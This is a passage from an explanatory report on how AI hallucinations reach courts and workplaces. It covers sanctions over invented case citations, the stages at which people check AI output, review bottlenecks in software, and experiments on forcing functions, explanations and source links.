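Wilner wrote that the false authorities had "persuaded (or at least intrigued)" him before he looked them up, according to ABA Journal's *Sanctions imposed for 'collective debacle' involving AI hallucinations and 2 firms*. He had almost included them in an order. He threw out Lacey's briefs on the issue, refused her request for the documents and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. Of this, $26,100 covered his work on the problem and $5,000 went toward State Farm's legal fees. He didn't penalize any individual lawyer.

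Lacey didn't have to pay, but she lost the chance to get the documents because of AI research she had no part in. Her lawyers pointed out that most of the false citations stated the law roughly correctly. Deloitte used a similar defense when it said that correcting its references hadn't changed its findings. Wilner called the lawyers' argument weak, and he was surely right about a legal brief. A judge deciding a disputed point needs to know which court made an earlier ruling and on what facts, and an invented case can't provide either.

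### When the judge signs the error

Judges in many state courts commonly rely on lawyers to draft their orders, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (2025) explains. If a draft cites a fake case, that citation can become part of the court's decision.

The Georgia appeals court dealt with such an order in *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025). Nimat Shahid had moved to Texas after separating from her husband. He divorced her after giving notice only by publication, and she asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that he hadn't tried hard enough to find her. The trial court refused in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases. The husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing and appears to have drafted the order. The appeals court suspected that AI had generated the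 cases but made no finding on how they got into the order.

The judge's signature made the false cases harder to challenge than Copeland's signature had. Appeals courts presume that trial courts follow the law, and they normally can't review a judge's factual findings without a transcript of the hearing, which Shahid didn't have. Shahid overcame the presumption by pointing out that neither case existed. This would probably have been harder if the order had misdescribed two real cases, because the error would have been less obvious.

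Lynch's brief on appeal didn't respond to Shahid's point. Eleven of its 15 citations were either invented or irrelevant. Lynch used one of those 11 to support a request that Shahid pay her client's legal fees. The court canceled the order, required a new hearing and fined Lynch $2,500, the most it could.

The problem has since recurred in Georgia courts. Berman (2026), in *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*, describes a June 2026 ruling about an order that the plaintiffs' lawyer had drafted. Berman also mentions a case in which a litigant forfeited the right to complain that a court had relied on fictional decisions. In a murder case, a prosecutor used AI to draft the order that the trial court used to deny the defendant a new trial. According to ABA Journal's *Prosecutor suspended by state supreme court for artificial intelligence use*, the Georgia Supreme Court noticed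 the incorrect filings, demanded an explanation and suspended the prosecutor.

Judges' own staff can introduce errors too. In 2025, two federal judges withdrew orders after their staff had used AI. The orders misquoted state law, mentioned people who weren't in the case and attributed false quotes to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

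Julien Neals, a judge in New Jersey, explained his order in a letter that the Senate committee later released. A law student intern had used ChatGPT for research without telling anyone, although the judge's office prohibited using it. Neals (2025) wrote that drafts normally go through several levels of review, but someone had filed this one by mistake before those reviews. The order stayed on the public record for 22 days before the defendants' lawyers pointed out the errors in a letter.

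In Mississippi, a clerk for Judge Henry Wingate used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft a temporary restraining order. Wingate (2025) said, much as Neals had, that an early draft had not gone through the usual review and that the defendants noticed. He replaced the order after three days. He now requires a second clerk to review every draft and staff to attach a printed copy of each cited case to the final version.

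The printouts are a sensible change because nobody can print a case that doesn't exist, so a missing printout would stand out. They would do less to catch a false quote attributed to a defendant, since it doesn't come from a case. And unless something stops staff from filing an unfinished draft, they could make the same mistake again and bypass the new checks.

### A large firm with good rules

Sullivan & Cromwell is a prominent New York firm with more than 900 lawyers. On April 9, 2026, it filed an emergency motion in a bankruptcy case involving Prince Global Holdings, a company linked to a large fraud. The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, told the court that the motion misquoted the bankruptcy code, misdescribed some authorities and cited a case that didn't exist (Legal Cheek, 2026).

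Andrew Dietderich, a partner at the firm, apologized to the judge on April 18. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026) describes the safeguards listed in his letter. The firm required two training courses on AI and tracked who completed them. It also told lawyers in its manual to "trust nothing and verify everything". But whoever prepared the motion didn't follow the AI policy, and a separate review of the citations missed the errors.

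The firm made about 40 corrections to the motion and related documents, not all of them for AI errors. Some fixed the formatting of references to human rights reports, and others fixed mistakes that were partly or wholly human, according to the letter. Above the Law reported that the liquidators trying to recover money for the fraud's victims lost a couple of weeks.

The firm already had most of what companies usually promise after an AI error: a policy, training and a second review. The second review's failure is the most surprising, because looking up the nonexistent case would have revealed the problem. The letter doesn't explain what the reviewers did, but they may have checked the format of the citations without opening every case. Boies Schiller Flexner had more to gain than the reviewers did from opening the cases.

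### Who has to check?

In US federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure makes the person who signs a document responsible for checking it. The signature certifies that the legal arguments have a proper basis, as far as the signer knows after a reasonable inquiry. The rule was in force long before chatbots and applies no matter who or what wrote the first draft.

The American Bar Association, the main US lawyers' organization, applied existing duties to AI in Formal Opinion 512 (2024). The opinion requires managers at law firms to set clear policies on AI but doesn't prescribe a fixed amount of checking. In a passage quoted by Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, it says the amount "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task". That flexibility makes sense for a summary of a long contract, which a lawyer might check by sampling, but it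 is hard to justify not opening every case cited in a brief.

Lawyers still need to check the output of tools made for legal work. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research published in 2025 that found error rates of 17–33% for legal research systems that retrieve real documents before answering. Newer versions may do better, but Copeland used two tools made for lawyers and couldn't say which tool, if any, had produced the errors.

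Some judges also require lawyers to certify that they have checked AI material. The law firm Ropes & Gray describes one such order in New York that covers text drafted with AI but not research done with it. That kind of order could easily have failed to cover the problem in *Lacey*, where AI tools supplied research for an outline. The K&L Gates lawyers could also have certified truthfully that they hadn't used AI. A 2026 change to one state's court rules avoids this weakness by requiring filers to verify that all their authorities exist and are cited accurately. The federal Fifth Circuit appeals court considered an AI certification rule but decided not to adopt it.

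In England, the High Court dealt directly with handoffs in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). In one of the two cases it considered together, a solicitor had relied on legal research by his own client, and 18 of the 45 cases cited didn't exist. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research, or rely on someone else's AI research, must check the results against authoritative sources. It also expected the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to ensure this. Under that standard, the K&L Gates associate would have had to check the cases in Copeland's outline even though he trusted Copeland.

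More than a year after the ruling, a senior prosecutor cited a case that did not exist to the same court. The reference apparently came from an AI answer to an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026).

### What do 2,334 cases show?

The researcher Damien Charlotin started his database of AI errors in court in April 2025. He finds cases through tips, targeted searches and software that extracts details from decisions. By November 23, 2026, he had identified 2,334 cases (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

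Charlotin's database normally includes a case only if a court found, or at least implied, that someone relied on AI-invented material. An opponent's accusation isn't enough, although it includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. Many entries record only a warning, so the total isn't a count of sanctions.

Vaquill AI downloaded the data on October 12, 2026 and counted 1,492 entries from the United States. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of them, or 59%, and lawyers for 587, or 39%. For the UK, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally classifies 64 of 100 entries as involving people without lawyers and 18 as involving lawyers. The other 18 are mixed or unclear. The list also includes suspected and disputed cases.

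As with the consulting reports, nobody knows how many documents each group prepared with AI, so these shares don't show which group makes more errors per document. If US lawyers filed nine AI-assisted documents for every one filed by people representing themselves, those people's error rate would be about 14 times the lawyers' rate. If they filed twice as many as lawyers, the lawyers' rate would be higher. The database also leaves out errors that a judge noticed but didn't mention in a decision.

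Charlotin told Robert that there aren't many cases, "all things considered", which is reasonable given how many documents courts receive. But a small number of proven cases could also mean that people catch few of the errors.

The quarterly count has fallen in 2026, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth had 117 by late November. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools. But part of it may disappear as late cases are added to the database. The database grew by 150 entries between October 10 and November 23. At most 117 of these can date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 must be older cases, assuming Charlotin didn't remove any entries.

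The errors may also be getting harder to detect. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit observed that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or misstatements of the law (quoted in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, Calvert, 2026). These errors take longer to find than invented cases, so a decline in invented cases could hide a rise in false quotes and misstatements.

### Do sanctions reduce errors?

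In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison suspected that the publicity around *Mata v. Avianca* would "inoculate a lot of lawyers", but in *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) called that assumption naive. By Vaquill AI's count, US entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

Neither that increase nor the recent fall shows whether sanctions work. Lawyers' use of AI also grew, and without sanctions the number might have risen even faster. Charlotin started collecting cases only in 2025, so the earlier years may be less complete. Better models could explain the recent fall.

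Some lawyers have kept citing fake cases even after a warning. According to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, an Alabama lawyer promised not to cite made-up cases again, then cited one in the next sentence. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York lawyer who filed 23 false citations on appeal, many of them after learning of the problem, and argued that 90% of the citations were accurate. The court imposed a $5,000 sanction for this conduct. These examples don't show how many other lawyers became more careful after reading about them.

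The fines alone are probably too small to change lawyers' behavior much. Among US cases involving lawyers in which the database gives a dollar amount, the median is $3,000. Suppose, to use two invented figures, that checking every citation in a brief takes $1,500 of a lawyer's time and that one unchecked brief in 20 leads to a fine. At the median fine, not checking would cost an average of $150 per brief, a tenth of the cost of checking. With a payment as large as the one in *Lacey*, the average would be about $1,555, roughly the cost of checking. Many lawyers, though, will worry more about suspension, losing the case or losing the client.

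Sanctions can also affect how lawyers behave after someone finds an error. In two 2026 cases summarized by Vaquill AI, federal appeals courts indicated that they might have imposed lighter penalties if the lawyers had been more open. This gives lawyers a reason to admit using AI, which the intelligence manager at West Midlands Police arguably lacked. Courts have also criticized partial corrections like the one in *Lacey*. In Oregon, a court accused lawyers of a coverup after they deleted false cases but kept the legal claims those cases had supported. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware case in which the lawyer removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but left the false descriptions of the cases.

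Researchers could test whether sanctions prevent errors by looking up every citation in a random sample of filings from several courts each year, including citations that no opponent or judge had questioned. If errors fell faster in courts that had recently introduced tougher penalties than in similar courts that hadn't, better AI models would be unlikely to explain the difference, because lawyers in both groups could use the same models.

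## Where in the workflow does checking actually happen?

People seem to check AI output mostly when it is about to leave their organization, or when a mistake could hurt them personally. They probably check early internal work less, but nobody has measured how often people check the same kind of claim at different stages. Professional checkpoints such as code reviews and audits also come late, and the people doing them can approve a correct calculation that starts from a false premise. Even these checkpoints can weaken as AI produces more work. At one software company, the share of code changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.

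### Checking before work leaves the organization

The analyst at the dishwasher company might well have checked the size of the Polish market if the figure had been for a loan application. In an internal memo, the figure seems provisional. The analyst expects somebody to research it properly before the company spends any money, while the head of sales assumes the analyst already has. If most people think this way, most checking will happen when work is nearly finished or about to leave the organization, after the premise has shaped the plan.

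The most direct evidence comes from *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria. Participants described a routine of checking AI-assisted work before using or sharing it. They worried most about claims they couldn't trace to a source when a document was going outside the firm, where somebody might ask them to justify it, and less when they were exploring ideas internally. These findings rely on participants' accounts of their own habits, and the researchers didn't count the checks.

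People also check AI output because an error could have consequences for them. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a study from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week. Each was asked for three real examples of that use. Avoiding a bad outcome was one reason 116 participants gave for thinking critically. One double-checked pharmacy training records because a reviewer would read them and an error could lead to suspension. Others worried about faulty code, outdated information or offending a supervisor.

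Fewer people mentioned the kind of reasoning the hypothesis predicts. Fifty-five said they hadn't thought critically because the task was trivial, such as summarizing meeting minutes. Another 14 said the output, such as a picture they needed only for reference, was secondary to their goal. But a wrong figure in the minutes can end up in next month's plan, so a task that looks trivial to the person doing it may matter a great deal to a colleague.

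Lee and colleagues found no clear difference in critical thinking between creating something, looking for information and getting advice. These categories don't correspond to early and late work, so the result doesn't count against the hypothesis. Participants also chose from nine narrower categories, including generating an idea and producing a finished item. Comparing those two would come closer to testing the hypothesis, but the analysis used only the three broad categories.

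Some early work gets less checking because time runs out. *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026) looked at hackathons, short events at which teams build a first version of a program. Participants who preferred to review AI code in small pieces stopped doing so under pressure and accepted larger pieces with less scrutiny. The deadline explains this at least as well as the fact that the code was only a first version, so a team rushing to finish a board paper might also check less.

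People can also treat a draft as provisional and still believe in checking it. In *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering* (2026), academics who study software said they used AI to brainstorm titles or draft part of an introduction. They insisted on double-checking its output, though they may not always do so when they are busy.

### Who pays for the check?

The person who does the checking often gains little from it. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) show mathematically that rational workers may check less than their employer would want. A tiny difference in two workers' ability to verify can also lead them to behave completely differently.

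The earlier rule that checking pays when *p* × *d* × *L* > *c* gives a simple version of this result. Suppose one claim in 20 is wrong and each check costs the analyst effort worth €15. If an error gets through, the analyst personally suffers the equivalent of a €400 loss. Checking is then worthwhile for the analyst only if the chance of finding an error is above

15 ÷ (0.05 × 400) = 0.75.

An analyst who would find 76% of errors checks everything, while a colleague who would find 74% checks nothing. The company would want both to check, because it could lose over €1 million.

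This could explain why checks gather at the boundary, where the analyst's name on a published report raises the personal cost of an error.

### What workers say about checking

Participants in Lee and colleagues' study reported critical thinking in 555 of their 936 examples, or 59%. Critical thinking included improving a prompt or adjusting the tone of an email, so the 59% doesn't measure how often they verified outputs. In written answers, 114 of the 319 participants described comparing AI output with outside sources, and 23 described checking the sources the AI cited.

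People were less likely to report critical thinking when they were confident that the AI could do the task. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale roughly halved the odds. For example, one more point would reduce odds of 3 to 2 (a 60% probability) to 3 to 4 (about 43%). Confidence in their own ability to do the task raised the odds by about 30% per point.

These correlations are based on people's own reports of their behavior. Trust in the AI may make people careless, but catching it in a mistake may also make them both more critical and less confident in it. Either way, the pattern is a problem at the idea stage, when people often ask about subjects they don't know. The analyst, for example, has little confidence in their own knowledge of Polish dishwashers but may trust the model a lot.

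The largest survey on the question covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) reports that 66% of employees who used AI had relied on its output at work without evaluating it. That total combines 42% who said they did so sometimes or more often with 24% who said they did so rarely, a group that could include someone who checks 19 outputs out of 20.

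In the same survey, about half the employees said they engaged critically with AI most of the time or always. The survey was anonymous, but people may still have overstated how careful they were.

Newer surveys give reassuring or alarming answers depending on the question:

- Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) surveyed 20,000 people who used AI at work, and 86% said they treated its output as "a starting point, not a final answer".
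- In a Workday survey, 77% of daily users said they audited AI work at least as rigorously as human work, HR Dive reports.
- Resume Now's *AI Oversight Gap Report* found that 40% of US workers reviewed AI output every time and 35% did so only rarely or occasionally.
- GoTo, a software company, found that 43% of employees had used AI content despite suspecting that it was poor or might contain errors.

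Microsoft's 86% is less reassuring than it seems, because the analyst also treated €480 million as a starting point, and the company then built a business case and a budget on it. Workday's 77% has a similar weakness, because a manager who has never checked the figures in a colleague's memo can leave them unchecked in an AI's memo and still be equally rigorous.

It is also unclear whether Resume Now's published percentages for reviewing cover all 1,012 respondents or only the 40% who said they had used AI for work, so some respondents may have described what they would do rather than what they do. Resume Now, Microsoft, Workday and GoTo all sell products to workers or employers. None of their survey questions distinguishes a first idea from a final document.

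### What people do in the chat

Records of conversations avoid the problem of faulty memories. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) used a model to classify 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. In 1,209 of them, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, an app or code.

| What the user did | Difference when Claude produced an artifact |
|---|---|
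| Clarified the goal | +14.7 percentage points |
| Specified a format | +14.5 points |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 points |
| Checked facts | −3.7 points |
| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 points |

Users gave more instructions for these outputs but questioned them slightly less, possibly because a polished document looks finished. If so, people relax when work looks final as well as when it looks provisional, which would complicate the hypothesis. An AI's first answer about Poland can go unchecked for both reasons, since the company regards it as early research and it looks like a finished report.

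Anthropic gives two other explanations. Accuracy may matter less for many artifacts, such as the layout of an app. Users may also check elsewhere, by running the code or sending a draft to a colleague. If they usually leave checking until then, we should expect the lower figures. To find out, researchers would have to follow documents after they leave the chat.

Users who kept refining an answer over several messages were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as those who didn't. But more demanding tasks may lead people both to refine answers and to question the reasoning, so telling analysts to send more messages wouldn't necessarily make them check more.

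### Workslop

*Workslop* is AI-generated work that looks polished but lacks the substance to move a task forward, so the recipient has to check it, interpret it or do it again. *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term. The research came from Stanford's Social Media Lab and BetterUp, which sells workplace coaching.

Of the 1,150 full-time US employees surveyed, 40% had received workslop in the past month, according to Fortune (2025). Just under half of it came from peers, while 18% of respondents had received it from people who reported to them and 16% from managers or other superiors.

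*Why People Create AI “Workslop”* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, January 2026) looked at the senders. In it, 53% of employees admitted that at least some of the AI work they sent to colleagues was unhelpful, low effort or low quality, and one in ten said this about at least half of it. The article reports that 41% had received workslop, but it appears to draw on the same 1,150 people as the earlier article, so the two don't show that workslop increased.

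The senders mostly said they were overstretched, and 41% of employees said their leaders had encouraged them to use AI without giving detailed instructions. An employee who has to show that they use AI but has no time to check the output can satisfy their boss by sending it to somebody else.

*What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), a study done without BetterUp's involvement, found the same complaint. About 19% of respondents said that AI moved work to the recipient when the sender skipped reviewing or editing. One respondent particularly disliked emails labeled with a request to verify AI-generated content, because the sender was "subcontracting the work to ME!" The complaint is fair, but the label does show where the claim came from. The head of sales at the dishwasher company would have been better off with such a label, because nothing showed that a model had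 supplied the €480 million.

People who receive poor AI work often can't send it back. *AI promised to revolutionize productivity* (MacLellan, 2025) quotes a project manager who received such work from her supervisor. She felt uncomfortable confronting the supervisor or asking her to redo it, so she did the work herself. That probably removed the errors, but it gave the supervisor no reason to check the next document more carefully. A junior analyst who receives a wrong market size from the head of sales may not even correct it, because changing the figure would show that the analyst doubted it.

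The cost estimate needs some unpacking. Respondents said they spent nearly two hours on each piece of workslop, which the researchers valued at $186 a month. The survey is also the source of the $9 million a year quoted alongside the theory of knowledge decay. That total works out only if 41% of a company's 10,000 employees lose $186 a month:

10,000 × 0.41 × $186 × 12 = about $9.2 million.

Even then, AI may account for only a small part of the cost. One of the researchers told AB magazine that the two hours were only about 20 minutes more than recipients would have spent if the sender hadn't used AI, so poor work from colleagues evidently takes a long time to deal with in any case. On that basis, AI would account for roughly a sixth of the total, or about $1.6 million. If the sender saved an hour by using AI, the company could even gain time overall, although the recipient would still lose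 time.

All these figures depend on employees' memories. The January article also claims that trust within a team "reduced workslop by 61%", but a survey taken at one time can't show which came first, and receiving workslop makes people trust their colleagues less. BetterUp's chief executive is one of the article's three authors, and the company benefits if employers decide they need to work on trust. That interest doesn't make the findings wrong, but it makes support from the independent study more useful.

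More importantly, people can report only the workslop they notice. A recipient who finds a document confusing will probably get suspicious and check it. The Polish memo was clear, useful and 95% correct, so the head of sales would have had no reason to mention it in a survey.

### Four professional checkpoints

Several professions have a fixed point at which someone other than the author checks the work. These checkpoints test different things, and some would not catch a wrong premise.

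| Checkpoint | When it usually happens | What it tests | Would it catch a wrong premise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review and automated tests | Before a change becomes part of the program | Whether the code works and meets the team's standards | Rarely, unless a reviewer questions what the program is for |
| Financial audit | Mostly after the end of the financial year | Whether the accounts fairly reflect the company's finances | Only if it affects an important figure in the accounts |
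| Independent validation of a bank's model | Before the bank relies on the model, and again later | The model's data, assumptions, method and results | Often, if it is part of the model |
| Editorial fact-checking | After the draft and before publication | Whether each factual statement matches a source | Yes, if the draft states it as a fact |

Suppose the dishwasher company writes a program that plans its stock by multiplying the market size by the company's expected share. An *automated test* runs the program and compares the result with the expected answer. With a market of €480 million and a share of 5%, the program returns €24 million and passes. A colleague reading the code would find nothing wrong either. Some software teams check earlier. In the projects that Menzies and colleagues studied, teams reviewed the requirements before they wrote the code. But such a review would catch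 a wrong market size only if somebody asked where the figure came from.

An *audit* would also miss the error at first. Auditors compare a company's accounts with evidence such as contracts, invoices and bank records. The invoices for the Polish warehouse could all be genuine, and auditors don't give an opinion on whether renting it was a good idea. Auditing standards do require them to examine the assumptions behind important estimates. If poor Polish sales forced the company to reduce the value of its assets there, the auditors would look at its sales forecasts and might find the wrong market size. By then, the company would have spent most of the money.

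*Model validation* is the checkpoint best suited to finding a wrong premise. When a bank uses a model to estimate, for example, how many borrowers will fail to repay their loans, people who didn't build the model examine its assumptions as well as its calculations, and later compare its predictions with what happened. They could reject a model with perfect arithmetic because it assumed that house prices would never fall.

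On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators replaced a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It keeps validation as a core element but explicitly excludes generative AI and AI agents, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*.

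The guidance is also not binding. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one of the regulators as saying that it "does not set forth enforceable standards". KPMG (2026) explains that regulators can still criticize a bank if poor management of its models contributes to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The regulators also plan to request information about banks' use of AI models.

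If a bank's staff put a chatbot's assumption into an ordinary lending model, a validator should still question it, because the guidance covers that model. The same assumption in a memo about opening branches in Poland would probably never reach a validator.

*Fact-checkers* at magazines check a draft's factual statements against documents or with the people involved. A fact-checker would ask the analyst for the source of the €480 million, open it and find the error. Lawyers have a similar duty to check the cases they cite. But fact-checking, like other source checks, can't reveal an option that the draft leaves out.

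Finding a problem this late doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. In 2014, a fact-checker at *Rolling Stone* noted that nobody had interviewed a man whom the magazine was about to quote in an article about an alleged rape. The article was nearly finished by then, so the editors had a reason to keep it. According to Columbia Journalism School's 2015 review, they didn't make clear to readers that the magazine hadn't interviewed him. The magazine later retracted the article.

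All four checkpoints examine something that already exists, such as a program, a set of accounts, a model or an article. That partly supports the hypothesis, but only fact-checking and audits happen mainly at the organization's boundary. Code review and model validation happen inside it, often before anyone outside could see the result. They show that organizations can require checks on internal work when they know other work will depend on it.

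### When reviewers can't keep up

Software companies keep unusually good records of checking. A programmer normally submits each change as a *pull request*, which colleagues can read and comment on before they merge it into the program. AI lets programmers write more code, but their colleagues don't necessarily have more time to read it.

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 data from Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, and the average request was 154% larger. Review time rose by 91% and the number of bugs by 9%. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that reviewers find fewer defects in large changes, and that time pressure makes them more likely to miss defects or approve code hastily.

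*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one company before and after it set a "2x" target for its developers. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. After the target, pull requests written with AI took 22% longer from start to finish than comparable ones by the same people. The queue for substantial reviews never returned to its earlier speed.

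The share of pull requests that people review can fall even while reviewers are working harder. Suppose the company had 100 pull requests a week before the target and 200 afterwards. People would have reviewed 89 a week before and 136 afterwards, but the number without any human review would have risen from 11 to 64.

Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to change, show a different pattern. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that in every month studied, pull requests from AI agents had a lower median time to merge than those from people. They were also less likely to get a review, although this gap was narrowing. A short wait doesn't show that a team has enough reviewers, because code can be merged quickly by skipping review, and agents may also submit simpler changes.

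The median wait can also mislead. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) examined two open-source programs for running language models. In the most recent period, half the pull requests merged within about a day, but the slowest tenth took at least two weeks. The researchers suggest that the slow ones may be complex changes needing long discussion. A manager who watched only the median could miss a shortage of people able to review the changes that matter most.

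Most companies couldn't produce similar figures for their memos. If AI doubled the number of memos reaching the head of sales, there might be no visible queue, because the head of sales could spend half as long on each.

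## Which ways of checking catch errors early, and what do they cost?

The most useful checks let people quickly compare a claim with evidence that the model did not produce. Writing down an answer before seeing the AI's can help people resist wrong advice, but newer tests of this and similar methods have had mixed results. Links to sources help people who open them, but many people don't. A second reviewer often adds little after seeing the first reviewer's conclusion. Since no company can check every claim, it also needs a way to choose which ones to check and to keep track of the rest.

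### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that makes people stop and think before they accept an answer. Doctors already use some, such as ruling out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs in an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong because it had overlooked the main source of carbohydrates.

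Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. With the forcing designs, participants either chose before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their choice, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

| Picked the right ingredient to replace | No AI | AI's suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
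| Questions on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people followed it 64% of the time if its suggestion appeared at once and 48% of the time with a forcing design, but people with no AI still did far better on those questions. Over the whole test, forcing made almost no difference, apparently because people lost most of what they gained from resisting bad suggestions by following fewer good ones. The three designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that choosing first works better than a 30-second wait.

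The evidence is mixed on whether people liked the most effective designs least, as Buçinca and colleagues conclude. People who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, and people rated the forcing designs as more complex. But average liking and trust were not significantly lower for the forcing designs.

In a newer test, *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 US doctors written cases and a customized version of GPT-4. Doctors scored 75% without AI, 82% when they answered first and then consulted the model, and 85% when they saw the model's answer first. The difference between the last two scores could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored significantly higher, by about 9 percentage points. The model alone averaged 87%, so doctors mostly gained by following it. Answering first is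 more useful when the AI is often wrong.

When doctors answered first and pasted their answers into the chat, those answers also influenced the model, even though it had instructions to analyze the case independently before considering them. In a sample of 58 cases, the model listed all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it hadn't. An analyst who wants a second opinion should therefore write down their own answer but keep it out of the chat.

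Other forcing methods have had disappointing results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, a second had to say what would happen if a key step changed or failed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

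People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and people who imagined a change or failure accepted the most, but neither group differed significantly from people who had no prompt. When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the people who looked for assumptions gave less accurate feedback than those with no prompt. The study is therefore weak support for its recommendation to ask about assumptions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites another experiment, with 373 people, in which three forcing methods did not reduce the influence of AI advice on judgments about whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

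Committing to an answer first also requires people to know something about the question. The analyst at the dishwasher company could only have guessed the size of the Polish market, and a bad guess wouldn't have helped much in catching a bad answer. Listing the ways to sell in Poland before opening the chat would have been more useful and taken perhaps ten minutes. Siddique's competence-shadow model also supports that order.

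### When do explanations and links help?

An explanation helps people catch errors if checking it takes less effort than doing the task themselves. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, showed this with mazes. An AI suggested which exit to take and was right 80% of the time. Half of the participants also saw its route highlighted, and when the AI was wrong, that route went through a wall.

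Highlighting the route reduced how often people accepted a wrong exit in the largest mazes, but not in small or medium ones, because in the largest mazes following the line was much easier than searching for the way out. Written directions such as "left, up, right" didn't help. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the researchers paid more for correct ones, which suggests they were weighing the effort of checking against the reward.

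People can rarely check a chatbot's explanation at a glance. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 US adults answered difficult factual questions after seeing an AI's answer, which was sometimes wrong. Some of the AI's answers came with an explanation, links to three sources, or both. The last column below shows how often people would be right if the AI were right 80% of the time, calculated from the study's results.

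| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Would be right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 58% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 66% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 65% |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 69% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones, so they would improve the overall score while letting more errors through. Sources alone reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 points and still increased agreement with right ones.

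Some wrong answers had explanations that contradicted themselves. One put more than two-thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share about half. People agreed with 70% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. Checking whether the numbers in an answer are consistent takes a minute and needs no other source, but it would not have revealed the wrong size of the Polish market.

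Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), a small study of 12 students using nine AI systems, even the system whose references got the most attention had a click rate of only about 12%. Links can still make people more confident, according to research cited in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026). A warning about uncertainty may not help either. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), one way of displaying a model's uncertainty made people less likely to open its links than the standard display did.

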